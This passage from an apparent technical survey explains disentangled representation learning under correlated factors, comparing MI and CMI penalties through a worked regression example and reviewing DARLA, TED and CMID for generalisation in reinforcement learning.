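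Linear regression fails if the mixing involves more than two components, or if a factor such as colour has no natural order. A small neural network can replace it. With 1,000 labels, the network reduced the score for colour and size from 0.30 to 0.16, but the score for colour and viewing angle only from 0.25 to 0.20. The researchers drew these labelled examples from a distribution without the correlation, so the method relied partly on counterexamples, similar to the CoinRun levels with randomly placed coins.

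### Repair with pairs of images

The second repair changes the training data. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) trained a VAE on pairs of images that share some factors, without specifying which ones. For each pair, their algorithm compares the two images' codes component by component. It treats the components that differ least as shared and replaces each one's two values with an average.

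Averaging components across a pair of images penalises codes that mix factors. For example, the two people in a pair might have the same height but different foot lengths. In a code made of overall size and relative height, both components differ, so averaging either one loses information that the decoder needs. In a disentangled code, the height component is the same for both people, so averaging it loses no information. Locatello, Poole and colleagues proved that under certain conditions, including independent factors, a model that matches the distribution of such pairs must be disentangled.

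Träuble and colleagues tested the algorithm on correlated factors, which that proof does not cover. They trained 360 models on pairs of Shapes3D images that differed in exactly one factor. If that factor was one of the two correlated ones, they drew its new value from those that normally occur with the other factor's value, so the change was usually small and the pairs always preserved the correlation. These models were consistently much better disentangled than models trained on single images. At every correlation strength, they often scored a perfect 1 on DCI, a common measure that is highest when each component of the representation helps to predict only one factor. Another 1,020 models, trained on pairs that simulated deliberate changes to single factors, did similarly well.

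A model can learn to separate correlated factors without counterexamples, provided its training data includes pairs in which each factor changes on its own. This is easy to arrange in a simulator, where the researcher chooses the pairs. Locatello, Poole and colleagues suggest using nearby frames from a video, but this would not work for the two carts. Neither colour nor pole length changes during an episode, so a model could not learn to separate them by comparing frames from the same episode.

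### Why disentanglement scores mislead

Träuble and colleagues had to use their own pairwise score because the standard ones showed no clear trend as the correlation grew stronger. One reason is that the standard scores average over all the factors, so a single entangled pair changes them little. When they calculated these scores for the two correlated factors alone, only DCI clearly tracked the entanglement.

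A deeper problem is that many scores assume independent factors. Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, illustrate this with fruit. A component that encodes only shape still gives away a banana's probable colour, so a score that penalises any information about a second factor will mark down a perfect code. Instead, they require that a component tell nothing more about the other factors once its own factor is known, which is a condition on conditional mutual information (CMI). One of their two replacement scores, minimality, is the share of a component's information that concerns its main factor:

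$$m_{ij}=\frac{I(Z_j;Y_i)}{I(Z_j;X)},$$

where $Z_j$ is the component, $Y_i$ the factor and $X$ the image. The other, sufficiency, is the share of the factor's information that the component captures. In their tests on artificial codes, these were the only scores that always gave a perfect code full marks and also behaved as they wanted for mixed ones.

Some scores instead rate entangled codes too highly. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested scores on artificial codes whose degree of entanglement they controlled. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which matches each component with the factor it correlates with best, reached 0.97 for an entangled code when the factors were highly correlated. If height and foot length are almost perfectly correlated, most weighted sums of the two will correlate closely with both. DCI was better at separating entangled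 codes from disentangled ones, but it scored the entangled codes so close to zero that they were hard to distinguish from codes that had lost the information altogether.

Joshi and colleagues want a score to depend only on the encoder, whereas Almudévar and Ortega want the score of a mixed code to rise when its factors become more dependent, because more of what the component holds then concerns its main factor. In the cart example, a component that records both colour and pole length has a minimality of 0.78 on the training data but 0.50 once colour is uninformative, although the encoder has not changed. Joshi and colleagues' requirement seems better for predicting how an agent will cope with a correlation shift. At the least, researchers should also calculate scores on data without the correlation.

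These problems make it harder to judge newer methods that do not require independence. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) requires only that all combinations of component values be possible, however rare, and reports relative improvements of over 60% in disentanglement across many correlation shifts. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) uses conditional independence instead. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) trains a model so that mixing components from different images produces valid new images, an objective that does not penalise correlation. On Shapes3D, its DCI score was 0.84 without correlation and about 0.80 with one, two or three pairs of factors correlated at $\sigma=0.1$. This drop is small, but a DCI score averaged over all the factors could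 hide a much larger drop in the correlated pairs.

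## Unconditional and conditional independence compared in a regression solved by hand

*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) shows that labels don't keep correlated factors separate in the code. Even if researchers know the true value of every factor in each training image and train one part of the code to predict each factor, the parts still mix. The paper compares two constraints that researchers can add, zero mutual information (MI) between the parts and zero conditional mutual information (CMI), in an example simple enough to solve by hand.

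### Two factors and two noisy measurements

The example leaves its two factors abstract, but height and foot length can serve again. Let $s_1$ be a person's true height and $s_2$ the true foot length, both scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8 in the training data. Someone measures both with a sloppy tape:

$$x_1=s_1+n_1,\qquad x_2=s_2+n_2.$$

The errors $n_1$ and $n_2$ are independent and have variance 0.1, and everything follows a bell curve. The task is to estimate both true values from both measurements, $\hat s=Mx$, where $M$ is a matrix of weights. For plain regression, regression with MI forced to zero, and regression with CMI forced to zero, Funke and colleagues give these weights:

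$$M_{\text{plain}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.81&0.14\\0.14&0.81\end{pmatrix},\quad M_{\text{MI}}=\begin{pmatrix}1.07&-0.46\\-0.46&1.07\end{pmatrix},\quad M_{\text{CMI}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The top row of each matrix contains the weights used to estimate height. The first number is the weight on the height measurement, and the second, the off-diagonal entry, is the weight on the foot measurement. The table shows the variance explained, the share of the variation in the true values that the estimates capture.

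| Correlation at test | Plain regression | MI forced to zero | CMI forced to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, as in training | 91.9% | 69.8% | 90.9% |
| 0 | 87.6% | 65.0% | 90.9% |
| −0.8 | 83.3% | 60.1% | 90.9% |

The first two rows are the published results. The third is a new calculation using the error formula below, which also reproduces the first two.

Recomputing the table reveals two small apparent discrepancies. The paper gives $\sigma=0.1$, which in its notation means a noise variance of 0.01, but the printed weights require a noise variance of one tenth of the factors' variance. Both hold if each factor has variance 0.1. Only the ratio matters, so a factor variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1 give the same results. The exact identity matrix explains 90.0% of the variance, not the published 90.9%, which requires multiplying each estimate by $1/1.1$ to allow for the noise. This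 rescaling does not affect the CMI.

### Why noise makes the model use the correlation

The best weights for plain regression are

$$M=C_s(C_s+C_n)^{-1}=\frac{1}{0.57}\begin{pmatrix}0.46&0.08\\0.08&0.46\end{pmatrix},$$

where $C_s$ and $C_n$ hold the variances and covariances of the factors and the errors. If the tape were perfect, $C_n$ would be zero and $M$ would be the identity matrix, however strong the correlation. With a sloppy tape, the foot measurement helps to correct errors in the height measurement. Take a person whose height measures 1 unit above average. Plain regression estimates the true height at 0.95 if the foot also measures 1 above average, but at only 0.67 if the foot measures 1 below.

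This adjustment improves the estimates only while the correlation lasts. For a height estimate $\hat s_1=ax_1+bx_2$ and a test correlation $\rho$, the average squared error is

$$(1-a)^2+b^2-2(1-a)\,b\,\rho+0.1\,(a^2+b^2).$$

The correlation appears only in a term that contains $b$, the off-diagonal weight, so a change in the correlation has no effect when $b$ is zero. Plain regression explains about $87.6+5.4\rho$ per cent of the variance, where $\rho$ is the test correlation, so it beats the CMI solution when $\rho$ is above about 0.61. The CMI solution, which ignores the correlation, explains one percentage point less of the variance than regression if the correlation stays the same, and more than seven points more if it reverses.

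Funke and colleagues repeated the comparison over a wide range of noise levels and correlation strengths. Plain regression's performance dropped most under a correlation shift when the training correlation was strong and the noise was intermediate. With little noise, plain regression relies very little on the second measurement. They found a similar pattern in an artificial classification task with up to ten two-valued factors.

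### Why forcing MI to zero destroys information

For bell-shaped variables, zero MI means zero correlation. Suppose the two estimates use mirrored weights, $\hat s_1=ax_1+bx_2$ and $\hat s_2=bx_1+ax_2$. Their covariance is zero when

$$0.8\,(a^2+b^2)+2.2\,ab=0.$$

If $a$ is positive, $b$ has to be negative, with $b\approx-0.43a$. The height estimate must subtract part of the foot measurement to cancel the correlation between the two, but that correlation is mostly real, since tall people do have long feet. When both measurements are 1 above average, as is typical in training, this model estimates a height of only 0.61. When the height measurement is still 1 above average but the foot measurement is 1 below, it overshoots to 1.53.

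Funke and colleagues prove a general version of this as their Proposition 3.1. If $I(s_1;s_2)>0$ and the two parts of the code satisfy $I(z_1;z_2)=0$, then

$$I(z_k;s_k)<H(s_k)\quad\text{for at least one } k.$$

Here $H(s_k)$ is the entropy of factor $k$, the amount of information needed to specify it. So at least one part of the code must lack some information about its own factor.

The proof is by contradiction and rests on the same idea as in the cart example: if each part determined its factor exactly, the parts would have to be dependent because the factors are. For factors with separate values, a slightly longer argument gives the size of the loss:

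$$H(s_1\mid z_1)+H(s_2\mid z_2)\;\ge\;I(s_1;s_2)-I(z_1;z_2).$$

The left side is the information that the two parts fail to capture about their own factors. For the carts, if the colour and pole parts of a code have zero MI, the code loses at least the 0.71 bits that the two factors share, out of the 2 bits needed to specify both.

### Why conditioning on the true factor removes only the fragile part

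Funke and colleagues require two conditions instead:

$$I(z_1;z_2\mid s_1)=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad I(z_1;z_2\mid s_2)=0.$$

They assume that the factors are correlated because of a common cause, such as age for height and foot length. Someone who already knows a person's true height learns nothing more about foot length from the height measurement, which adds only the tape's error. If the height component still helps predict the foot component when the true height is known, it must contain some of the foot measurement.

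In the example, these conditions almost determine the weights. Let $z_1=ax_1+bx_2$ and $z_2=cx_1+dx_2$. Once $s_1$ is known, $x_1$ varies only through its error, with variance 0.1. The true foot length still has variance $1-0.8^2=0.36$, so $x_2$ has variance 0.46. The same holds the other way round when $s_2$ is known. The two conditions become

$$0.1\,ac+0.46\,bd=0,\qquad 0.46\,ac+0.1\,bd=0,$$

and together they require $ac=0$ and $bd=0$. So neither measurement can feed both components. Apart from codes in which one component is empty, this leaves two options: each component uses its own measurement, or the two are swapped. The swapped version predicts badly, so training for accuracy rules it out.

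The CMI solution keeps a good deal of dependence between the estimates. True height and foot length share 0.74 bits of information. The estimates from plain regression exaggerate this correlation, sharing 0.95 bits. The CMI solution's estimates share 0.54 bits, less than the true values do, because the independent errors weaken the link. Given the true height, the two estimates share 0.14 bits in plain regression and none in the CMI solution. Forcing MI to zero makes the mixing worse, raising this figure to 0.77 bits.

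### Training with shuffled codes

No simple formula gives the CMI for images, so Funke and colleagues train the encoder against a second network, the discriminator, which tries to detect dependence between parts of the code. Each round of training goes as follows.

1. The encoder turns a batch of labelled images into codes and splits each code into one part per factor.
2. A simple classifier for each factor predicts its label from that factor's part alone. The errors form the ordinary training loss.
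3. For each factor $k$, the program groups the images that have the same label for that factor. The codes in a group, as they stand, are the "real" examples.
4. Within each group, it makes "fake" codes by combining part $k$ from one image with all the other parts from another.
5. The discriminator receives a code and the group's label, and learns to tell real codes from fake ones. The encoder learns to make them indistinguishable while keeping the classifiers accurate.

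In symbols, the discriminator $D$ tries to maximise the following sum and the encoder tries to minimise it:

$$\sum_k \mathbb{E}\big[\log D(z^{\text{real}},s_k)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1-D(z^{\text{fake}},s_k)\big)\big].$$

If the best possible discriminator does no better than chance, real and fake codes have the same distribution within every group. Part $k$ is then independent of the other parts given factor $k$, so the CMI is zero.

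The version that minimises MI shuffles across the whole batch instead of within groups. Suppose half the faces in a dataset are men, half the faces smile, and 90% are either smiling men or unsmiling women. After shuffling across the whole batch, half the codes represent unsmiling men or smiling women, compared with 10% of real codes. The discriminator can identify many shuffled codes from these combinations alone, and the encoder can prevent this only by encoding sex or smiling less accurately.

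Shuffling among smiling faces leaves the proportion of men at 90%, so the combinations no longer distinguish fake codes from real ones. A trace of the person's sex in the smile part still can, because it matches the sex part in a real code but often doesn't in a fake one. The encoder can remove that trace without losing information about either factor.

### Hidden digits and unsmiling men

Funke and colleagues first tried the method on pairs of handwritten digits, each a 3 or an 8, partly covered by grey patches. The encoder had to identify both digits. In training, the two digits usually matched, so a visible 8 on the left was a useful clue to a half-hidden digit on the right. The patches correspond to the sloppy tape, and the researchers could vary both the amount of covering and the strength of the correlation. In their graphs, when the correlation changed at test, accuracy dropped with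 ordinary training and with an MI penalty, but stayed much steadier with the CMI penalty.

Their second test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, without added noise. They selected images so that being male had a correlation of 0.8 with smiling, and trained the encoder to recognise both attributes. The table shows each group's error rate on held-out images with the same correlation.

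| Group | Ordinary training | MI penalty | CMI penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsmiling women (common) | 4% | 24% | 9% |
| Smiling men (common) | 5% | 28% | 9% |
| Smiling women (rare) | 33% | 11% | 19% |
| Unsmiling men (rare) | 49% | 26% | 25% |

The CMI penalty roughly halved the error rate on unsmiling men, from 49% to 25%, but about doubled the error rates on the common groups. The unweighted average error rate over the four groups was 22.8% with ordinary training, 22.3% with the MI penalty and 15.5% with the CMI penalty. The CMI penalty therefore helps considerably when all four groups matter equally, but it does not eliminate the difference in error rates between common and rare groups. On photographs with their natural correlation, the error rate for unsmiling men fell from 51% to 29%.

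The model with the MI penalty did well on smiling women and badly on the common groups, so it can look good in a test where the correlation is reversed. The regression may explain why. In the regression, zero MI makes the model overshoot when the two measurements disagree. Overshooting increases the error of a numerical estimate, but a classifier that overshoots in the right direction still gives the right answer.

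The codes were also less entangled. On test images without the correlation, the DCI score was 0.46 for ordinary training, 0.60 with the MI penalty and 0.81 with the CMI penalty.

### An MI penalty that worked on medical images

More recent results are more favorable to unconditional MI. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. In 95% of the training images, patients of one sex had fluid and patients of the other did not. They measured how often a network gave a randomly chosen image with fluid a higher score than one without, so 50% is chance. On test images with the correlation reversed, ordinary training reached 46% and training with an MI penalty reached 85%. On test images without the correlation, the penalty raised the result from 79% to 88%.

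This does not contradict the proposition, which is about codes whose MI is exactly zero. In Müller and Berens's model, the diagnosis part of the code predicted the diagnosis with 80% accuracy, and the other part predicted sex with 90% accuracy. Two such parts cannot be independent in training data where diagnosis and sex nearly always go together, so the penalty must have left some MI between them, perhaps because it competes with the loss for accuracy. Müller and Berens also did not test on images where diagnosis and sex were as strongly correlated as in the training data, and the CelebA model with the MI penalty did badly on that kind of test. They did not try a CMI penalty.

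Showing the network the rare combinations more often, with no penalty on the code, is simpler and did nearly as well as the MI penalty on the X-rays. It scored 84% when the correlation reversed. On retinal scans with an artificial confounder, the MI penalty had a larger advantage, 97% to 90%.

### What the method needs to know

Funke and colleagues' method requires labels for the factors, though not for every image. In CelebA, it still did better than the alternatives under a correlation shift when only 5% of the labels for each factor were available. An agent usually has no such labels, and Dunion and colleagues designed their method, CMID, to work without them.

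Shuffling within groups also needs discrete factors, because hardly any two images share exactly the same value of a continuous factor such as height. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) avoids grouping by fitting a regression beforehand and then penalising the dependence between a network's predictions and a chosen variable.

Even for factors with separate values, the labels may be too coarse. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* tested this with coloured digits labelled only as even or odd. Each label covers several digits, and in training some of them appeared mostly in one colour. A digit's shape is therefore still correlated with its colour among even digits, and forcing the CMI to zero removes information about which digit it is. When the correlations reversed at test, the method of Funke and colleagues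 identified even and odd digits with 58.5% accuracy, compared with 79.2% for ordinary training. A new method that looks for the hidden sub-types and conditions on those reached 85.2%. Both CMI methods took longer to train than any of the others compared.

The discriminator may also be a weak point. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) studies a related fairness condition, that a prediction should be independent of an attribute such as race once the true outcome is known. Xu criticises adversarial training as unstable and shows that when the outcome and the attribute are discrete, the CMI can be estimated directly from frequencies in the data. However, Xu's CMI penalty applies to a model's predictions, and the CMI between parts of a high-dimensional code is harder to estimate.

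Researchers also have to decide in advance which correlations to ignore. In the regression, ignoring a correlation that stays at 0.8 only makes the estimates worse. Funke and colleagues suggest comparing data from several environments to find which correlations tend to change, but the method does not include this step.

Their results also depend on giving each classifier only the part of the code that belongs to its own factor, whereas an agent's policy normally receives the whole code. In the regression, the code with zero CMI is just the two measurements. A second regression that used both to estimate height would again produce the weights 0.81 and 0.14, and would be as vulnerable to a change in the correlation as plain regression.

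## Disentangling by time: the TED method and its predecessor DARLA

DARLA and TED, two methods from reinforcement learning, don't need the labels that Funke and colleagues' method needs. DARLA trains an encoder on collected images before the agent learns to act. TED trains its encoder alongside the policy and uses the order in which the images arrive.

### DARLA: an encoder trained first, then frozen

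*DARLA* (Higgins, Pal and colleagues, 2017) divides training into two stages. In the first, a simple agent moves around without reward and collects images, from which a β-VAE learns a code. In the second, the encoder's weights stay fixed while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learns a policy that takes the code as input. The researchers then put the agent in a changed environment and measure its zero-shot performance.

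Their first test used DeepMind Lab, a first-person 3D game. Picking up a can or a balloon earned a point, and picking up a hat or a cake lost one. While the policy was learning, balloons and cakes appeared in rooms with green or pink walls, but cans and hats appeared only in green rooms. The researchers then tested the policy with cans and hats in a pink room. An ordinary β-VAE failed because its rebuilt images lost the objects when β was high enough to separate the factors. The researchers solved this by comparing the original and rebuilt images through the features of another pre-trained network, rather than pixel by pixel.

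The second test used a robot arm that had to reach for an object. The policy was trained in simulation, then tested either in a new simulation, with new object colours and mostly new camera positions, or on a real arm.

The table shows the average reward per episode in the changed environments. A3C and episodic control are reinforcement learning algorithms, like DQN. The arm experiments used A3C.

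| Encoder | Lab, DQN | Lab, A3C | Lab, episodic control | Arm, new simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on reward | 1.9 | 5.3 | −0.4 | 97.6 | 94.6 |
| Entangled β-VAE, frozen | 3.5 | 15.7 | 5.7 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| Disentangled β-VAE, frozen (DARLA) | 10.3 | 19.7 | 11.4 | 100.9 | 108.2 |
| Disentangled β-VAE, then trained on reward | 13.4 | 1.4 | – | 86.6 | 99.3 |

The paper's headline figure, a median improvement of 270% over the agent trained only on reward, is for A3C in DeepMind Lab. On the arm, the improvements were 3% and 14%. In the original training environment, DARLA's return was roughly 20% lower than that of agents whose encoders could adapt to the task. Letting reward adjust DARLA's encoder closed this gap but ruined transfer with A3C. It did not harm transfer with DQN, and Higgins and colleagues could not explain the difference.

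The disentangled and entangled encoders had the same architecture and trained on the same images, so the comparison is fairly well controlled. However, they differed in β, which also limits how much information the code can hold. For the arm, the disentangled encoder used 8 of its 32 components, while the entangled one used all 32. Discarding detail might itself improve transfer, even without disentangling.

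The researchers also trained encoders with many values of β and found a correlation of 0.6 between a disentanglement score and the reward in the pink room. They computed the score by training a linear classifier to name the room and the object from the code, then testing it on combinations it had not seen. This is nearly the transfer test itself, so we should expect some correlation whether or not each factor has its own component.

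### How TED builds true and false pairs

Each image an agent sees depends on the one before, so the proof that images alone cannot guarantee disentanglement does not cover them. *Temporal Disentanglement of Representations for Improved Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Dunion, McInroe and colleagues, 2022) uses this order as a training signal. Its auxiliary task, TED, trains a classifier to detect whether two observations are consecutive. Each update goes as follows.

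1. The program takes a batch of consecutive observations, $o_t$ and $o_{t+1}$, from many episodes. Each observation is a stack of three frames, so it contains speeds as well as positions.
2. The encoder turns $o_t$ into a code. A copy of the encoder, whose weights slowly follow those of the original, does the same for $o_{t+1}$. The two codes form a true pair.
3. The program makes a false pair from the code of $o_t$ and a code from a different episode.
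4. It makes a second false pair from the code of $o_t$ and a code from another, non-consecutive moment in the same episode.
5. The classifier judges all three pairs. Its errors adjust both the classifier and the encoder, while the encoder also keeps learning from reward.

The classifier gives each pair a score $y$:

$$y=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\,\big|k_i z_i+k'_i z'_i+b_i\big|-\big(\bar k_i z_i+\bar b_i\big)^2\Big]+c.$$

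Here $z_i$ and $z'_i$ are the $i$-th components of the two codes, and the other symbols are numbers the classifier learns. The first term in the brackets compares a component's two values, and the second allows for how common the first value is. Suppose one component is +1 for a blue cart and −1 for a green one, with $k_i=k'_i=1$ and $b_i=0$. The first term is then 2 if the colours match and 0 if they differ, so a match raises the score.

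The function $\sigma(y)=1/(1+e^{-y})$ turns the score into a probability that the pair is true, and the loss is

$$-\alpha\big[\,2l\log\sigma(y)+(1-l)\log(1-\sigma(y))\big],$$

where $l$ is 1 for a true pair and 0 for a false one. True pairs count double because there are half as many of them. The weight $\alpha$ sets the importance of this loss relative to reward. (The paper prints a minus sign between the two terms, presumably by mistake, since that would reward the classifier for accepting false pairs.)

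The score adds up one contribution per component, and no term compares one component with another. So if the cart's position is spread over several components, the classifier cannot combine them to check whether the cart moved a plausible distance. The encoder can make the classifier more accurate by giving position its own component.

The classifier needs both kinds of false pair because some factors stay fixed during an episode and others change. Colour often differs between episodes, so a colour component helps to reject the first kind. To reject the second kind, where the colour is the same in both observations, the classifier needs factors that change from moment to moment, such as the cart's position or the pole's angle.

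Dunion and colleagues point out that no proof covers this mixture of factors. Earlier proofs by Hyvärinen and Morioka show that similar classifiers can recover independent factors if the statistics of all the factors stay constant over time, or if they all change. The statistics of colour stay constant, but those of an object's position change as the agent learns to control it.

### New colours and new levels

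Dunion and colleagues added TED to three base algorithms. Two of them, RAD and SVEA, already use data augmentation, training on randomly altered images to make the agent less sensitive to appearances. The tasks came from two sets of simulated control problems, the DeepMind Control Suite and Panda Gym, and included swinging up a pole on a cart, spinning an object with a robotic finger, walking, and reaching for a target with a robot arm. The colours varied within a small range during initial training. The researchers then switched to an equally large set of new colours and continued training.

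The experiments compared TED with the base algorithm alone and with three other methods: DrQ, which averages over several altered versions of each image; CURL, which trains the encoder to match altered versions of the same image; and DBC, which is designed to ignore details irrelevant to the task. The comparison also included an agent trained on both sets of colours from the start, an approach called domain randomisation. All results are averages over five seeds.

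The published graphs of return over time show both zero-shot performance, which is the return immediately after the switch, and how quickly each agent recovers afterwards. In many tasks, TED's return held up immediately after the switch. In others it fell, but TED then recovered faster than the other methods. During this recovery, the agent was collecting reward in the new colours and adjusting both its encoder and its policy. Some of the other agents did as well as TED in training but never fully recovered.

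Faster recovery is useful in practice, but it is weaker evidence that a policy can keep using the unchanged components. Dunion and colleagues suggest that TED's return sometimes falls because the policy still gives some weight to the colour components, even when they are separate from the rest.

TED did better than domain randomisation in many of the tasks with RAD, and about as well with SVEA, even though the domain randomisation agent had already trained on the test colours. The researchers think training on so many colours made the tasks harder to learn.

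The TED experiments with the third base algorithm, PPO, used two video games, CoinRun and Jumper. The agents trained on 100 hard levels and then moved to 100 new ones. TED improved zero-shot performance in Jumper. In both games, PPO with TED reached about the same return on the new levels as in training, while PPO alone did not. The CoinRun levels were ordinary ones with the coin at the right-hand end, so an agent that had only learned to run right could still pass the test.

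The researchers ran three further experiments, all with RAD on the cart and pole, to see which parts of TED matter. Using only one kind of false pair improved on RAD, but less than using both. An $\alpha$ of 100 worked best, and 200 was still good, whereas 50 gave too little weight to disentanglement. The best value has to be found for each task, and the researchers chose values from 0.25 to 200.

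In the third experiment, they replaced the classifier with an ordinary linear one that does not judge each component separately. This version also did better than RAD and worse than TED, so part of TED's benefit comes from learning which observations follow each other. TED's remaining advantage is the paper's most direct evidence that separating the components helps, and it comes from a single task.

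### Higher scores without better generalisation

To measure disentanglement, the researchers generated pairs of observations that shared the value of one factor, such as background colour, while all the other factors varied at random. They summed the absolute differences between the codes over 32 such pairs and used a linear classifier to predict the shared factor from the result. The classifier's accuracy is the disentanglement score. If the shared factor has its own component in the code, that component hardly differs within the pairs, so the classifier can identify the factor.

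| Method | Cart, RAD | Finger, RAD | Arm, RAD | Cart, SVEA | Walker, SVEA | Arm, SVEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base algorithm with TED | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Base algorithm alone | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| CURL | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| DrQ | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
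| DBC | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.34 |

(CURL, DrQ and DBC are not built on RAD or SVEA. The researchers ran them twice, with an encoder of the same size as the base algorithm's.)

TED raised the score of its base algorithm in all six cases. On the cart task with the SVEA-sized encoder, TED scored 0.64, lower than CURL (0.92) and DrQ (0.86), but it still recovered faster than either when the colours changed. The same happened on the finger task, where CURL scored 0.89 and TED 0.79.

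If the score is a good measure of disentanglement, something other than disentanglement must have helped TED to beat CURL. If it is a poor measure, the rise from 0.88 to 0.99 on the cart task is weak evidence that TED disentangles. Either way, it remains unproven that TED generalises better because its code is more disentangled. Adding TED raised the score and improved generalisation, but it might have done so through different mechanisms.

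### A later attempt to repeat the results

*Disentangling Latent Representations in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Haket, 2025), a master's thesis at TU Delft, reports mixed results from a new test of TED. On the colour tasks, TED was generally more robust than RAD. Haket also measured how much an agent's estimate of future reward changed when the same scene appeared in new colours. The average change on the cart task was 47.5 for RAD and 10.6 for TED, and on the finger task it was 11.4 for RAD and 0.3 for TED. The figures for RAD varied widely between seeds. Unlike the speed of recovery, this measure involves no further training, so it supports the claim that TED makes agents less sensitive to colour.

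In the video game CoinRun, by contrast, PPO alone learned fastest and had no noticeable drop on new levels, while TED lagged in training and did not catch up. Haket used easy levels rather than hard ones and attributed TED's poor result to unlucky starting weights. PPO alone also clearly beat TED in a car-racing game where the track's friction changed. Haket could not reproduce the disentanglement scores from the published description and judged the measure unreliable because it depended heavily on the variety of the images and the number of factors.

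The thesis also introduces a variant of TED that replaces the formula for each component with a small neural network. On the colour tasks it used only false pairs from the same episode, but still did about as well as TED on the cart and the arm. Its encoder gave similar codes to the same scene in old and new colours. When the colour is fixed for a whole episode, recording it doesn't help reject same-episode pairs, so this encoder may have handled new colours by largely ignoring them, which would work well on these tasks but is not disentanglement.

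More recent work also combines disentanglement with other techniques. Batra and Sukhatme (2024), in *Zero-Shot Generalization of Vision-Based RL Without Data Augmentation*, add an associative memory, a model that recovers stored patterns from altered versions of them. They report zero-shot generalisation to difficult visual changes without augmentation, and they prove that augmentation is a weak form of disentanglement. This may be why RAD already scored 0.88 on the cart task without TED. *Zero-Shot Visual Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (2025) reports similar success with a related design on simulated and real robots. Both results come from a combination of techniques, so it is hard to say how much disentanglement contributed.

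Time has also been a useful training signal in later work. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains an encoder to identify which task an agent is facing. The encoder got better disentanglement scores when trained to be consistent over time than when trained to reconstruct the data.

### Independent factors and unfamiliar colours

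DARLA and TED both assume that the factors are independent. Higgins and colleagues could arrange this for DARLA because they controlled the encoder's training images. In DeepMind Lab, those images showed every object in both rooms. For the robot arm, they used a policy that reached for invisible objects in random places, so the arm's position gave no information about the visible object's position.

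Dunion and colleagues acknowledge that the factors in TED's training data are generally not independent, because the data come from the agent's own behaviour. They give TED's loss a large weight partly so that the encoder learns its representation early in training, before the agent's behaviour has linked the factors. This would not help with the two carts, whose colours are correlated from the first episode.

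A calculation for the carts, using only false pairs from different episodes, shows how the correlation works against TED. The ideal score for a pair is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among true pairs to its frequency among false ones. A blue cart A appears in 47.5% of episodes, so pairs of observations of it make up 0.475 of the true pairs and $0.475^2$ of the false ones. The ideal score is therefore $\log_2(1/0.475)=1.07$ bits. For a green cart A, which appears in 2.5% of episodes, it is 5.32 bits. The scores for cart B are the same with the colours swapped.

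If one component records colour and another records the cart, each of the classifier's scores must be the sum of a colour term and a cart term. The scores for blue A and green B then have the same total as the scores for green A and blue B, because both pairs use the same four terms. But the ideal totals are 2.15 and 10.64 bits, so no disentangled code can produce them. An entangled code can, if one component records the colour and the other records whether the cart has its usual colour. The colour then contributes 1 bit to each score, and the other component contributes 0.07 bits for a usual colour or 4.32 for an unusual one. TED's objective therefore favours mixing the two factors, as the VAE's did with height and foot length.

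The tests in these papers could not expose this problem. In TED's colour experiments, colour carried no information about the right action during training, and the test colours were new, so this was an unseen-value shift. The new object colours in DARLA's arm simulation were also unseen values. DARLA's test in DeepMind Lab put familiar objects in a familiar room for the first time, which is a new combination of known values. But every room contained one kind of object that earned points and one that lost points, so wall colour never indicated what to pick up, and the agent had no shortcut to learn. Dunion and colleagues later compared TED with CMID, and this was their first test of TED on a shortcut that stopped working.

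## Conditional mutual information in reinforcement learning: how CMID works

CMID, the method that Dunion and colleagues tested on the two carts, works like Funke and colleagues' penalty, but instead of factor labels it uses past codes and actions, which the agent already has. It penalises the conditional mutual information (CMI) between each component of the code and all the others, given that component's previous value and the agent's previous action. The argument for conditioning on these two variables is based on a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects.

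### Forks, chains and colliders

In a causal graph, two variables can depend on each other only if an open path connects them, whichever way its arrows point. Whether the path is open depends on which variables are already known. *d-Separation Without Tears* (Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, 2000), a short tutorial, explains the rules.

In a fork, one cause has two effects, like the time of day in the traffic example. Knowing the cause closes the path.

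In a chain, one variable affects a second, which affects a third. For example, a car's accelerator pedal changes its speed, and its speed determines how far it travels in the next second. Someone who knows the speed can't predict that distance any better by also knowing the pedal's position.

A collider is a common effect of two causes. It works the other way round, because the path through it is closed until someone knows the effect. Suppose a car brakes whenever the light is red or a pedestrian is in the road. The light is red half the time, and there is a pedestrian 10% of the time, independently of the light. When the car brakes, there is a pedestrian 18% of the time. If it brakes at a green light, there is certainly a pedestrian, and if it brakes at a red light, the chance is back to 10%. So the light and the pedestrian become dependent once someone knows the car braked. Knowing a consequence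 of the braking, such as a squeal of tyres, also makes them dependent.

### Two boats and one joystick

An invented example shows why CMID's conditioning set has two parts. An agent steers a red toy boat and a white one with a single joystick. The boats are on separate ponds, so neither can affect the other. Each push of the joystick moves both boats, and the wind independently moves each one a little. The agent's representation has one component for each boat's position.

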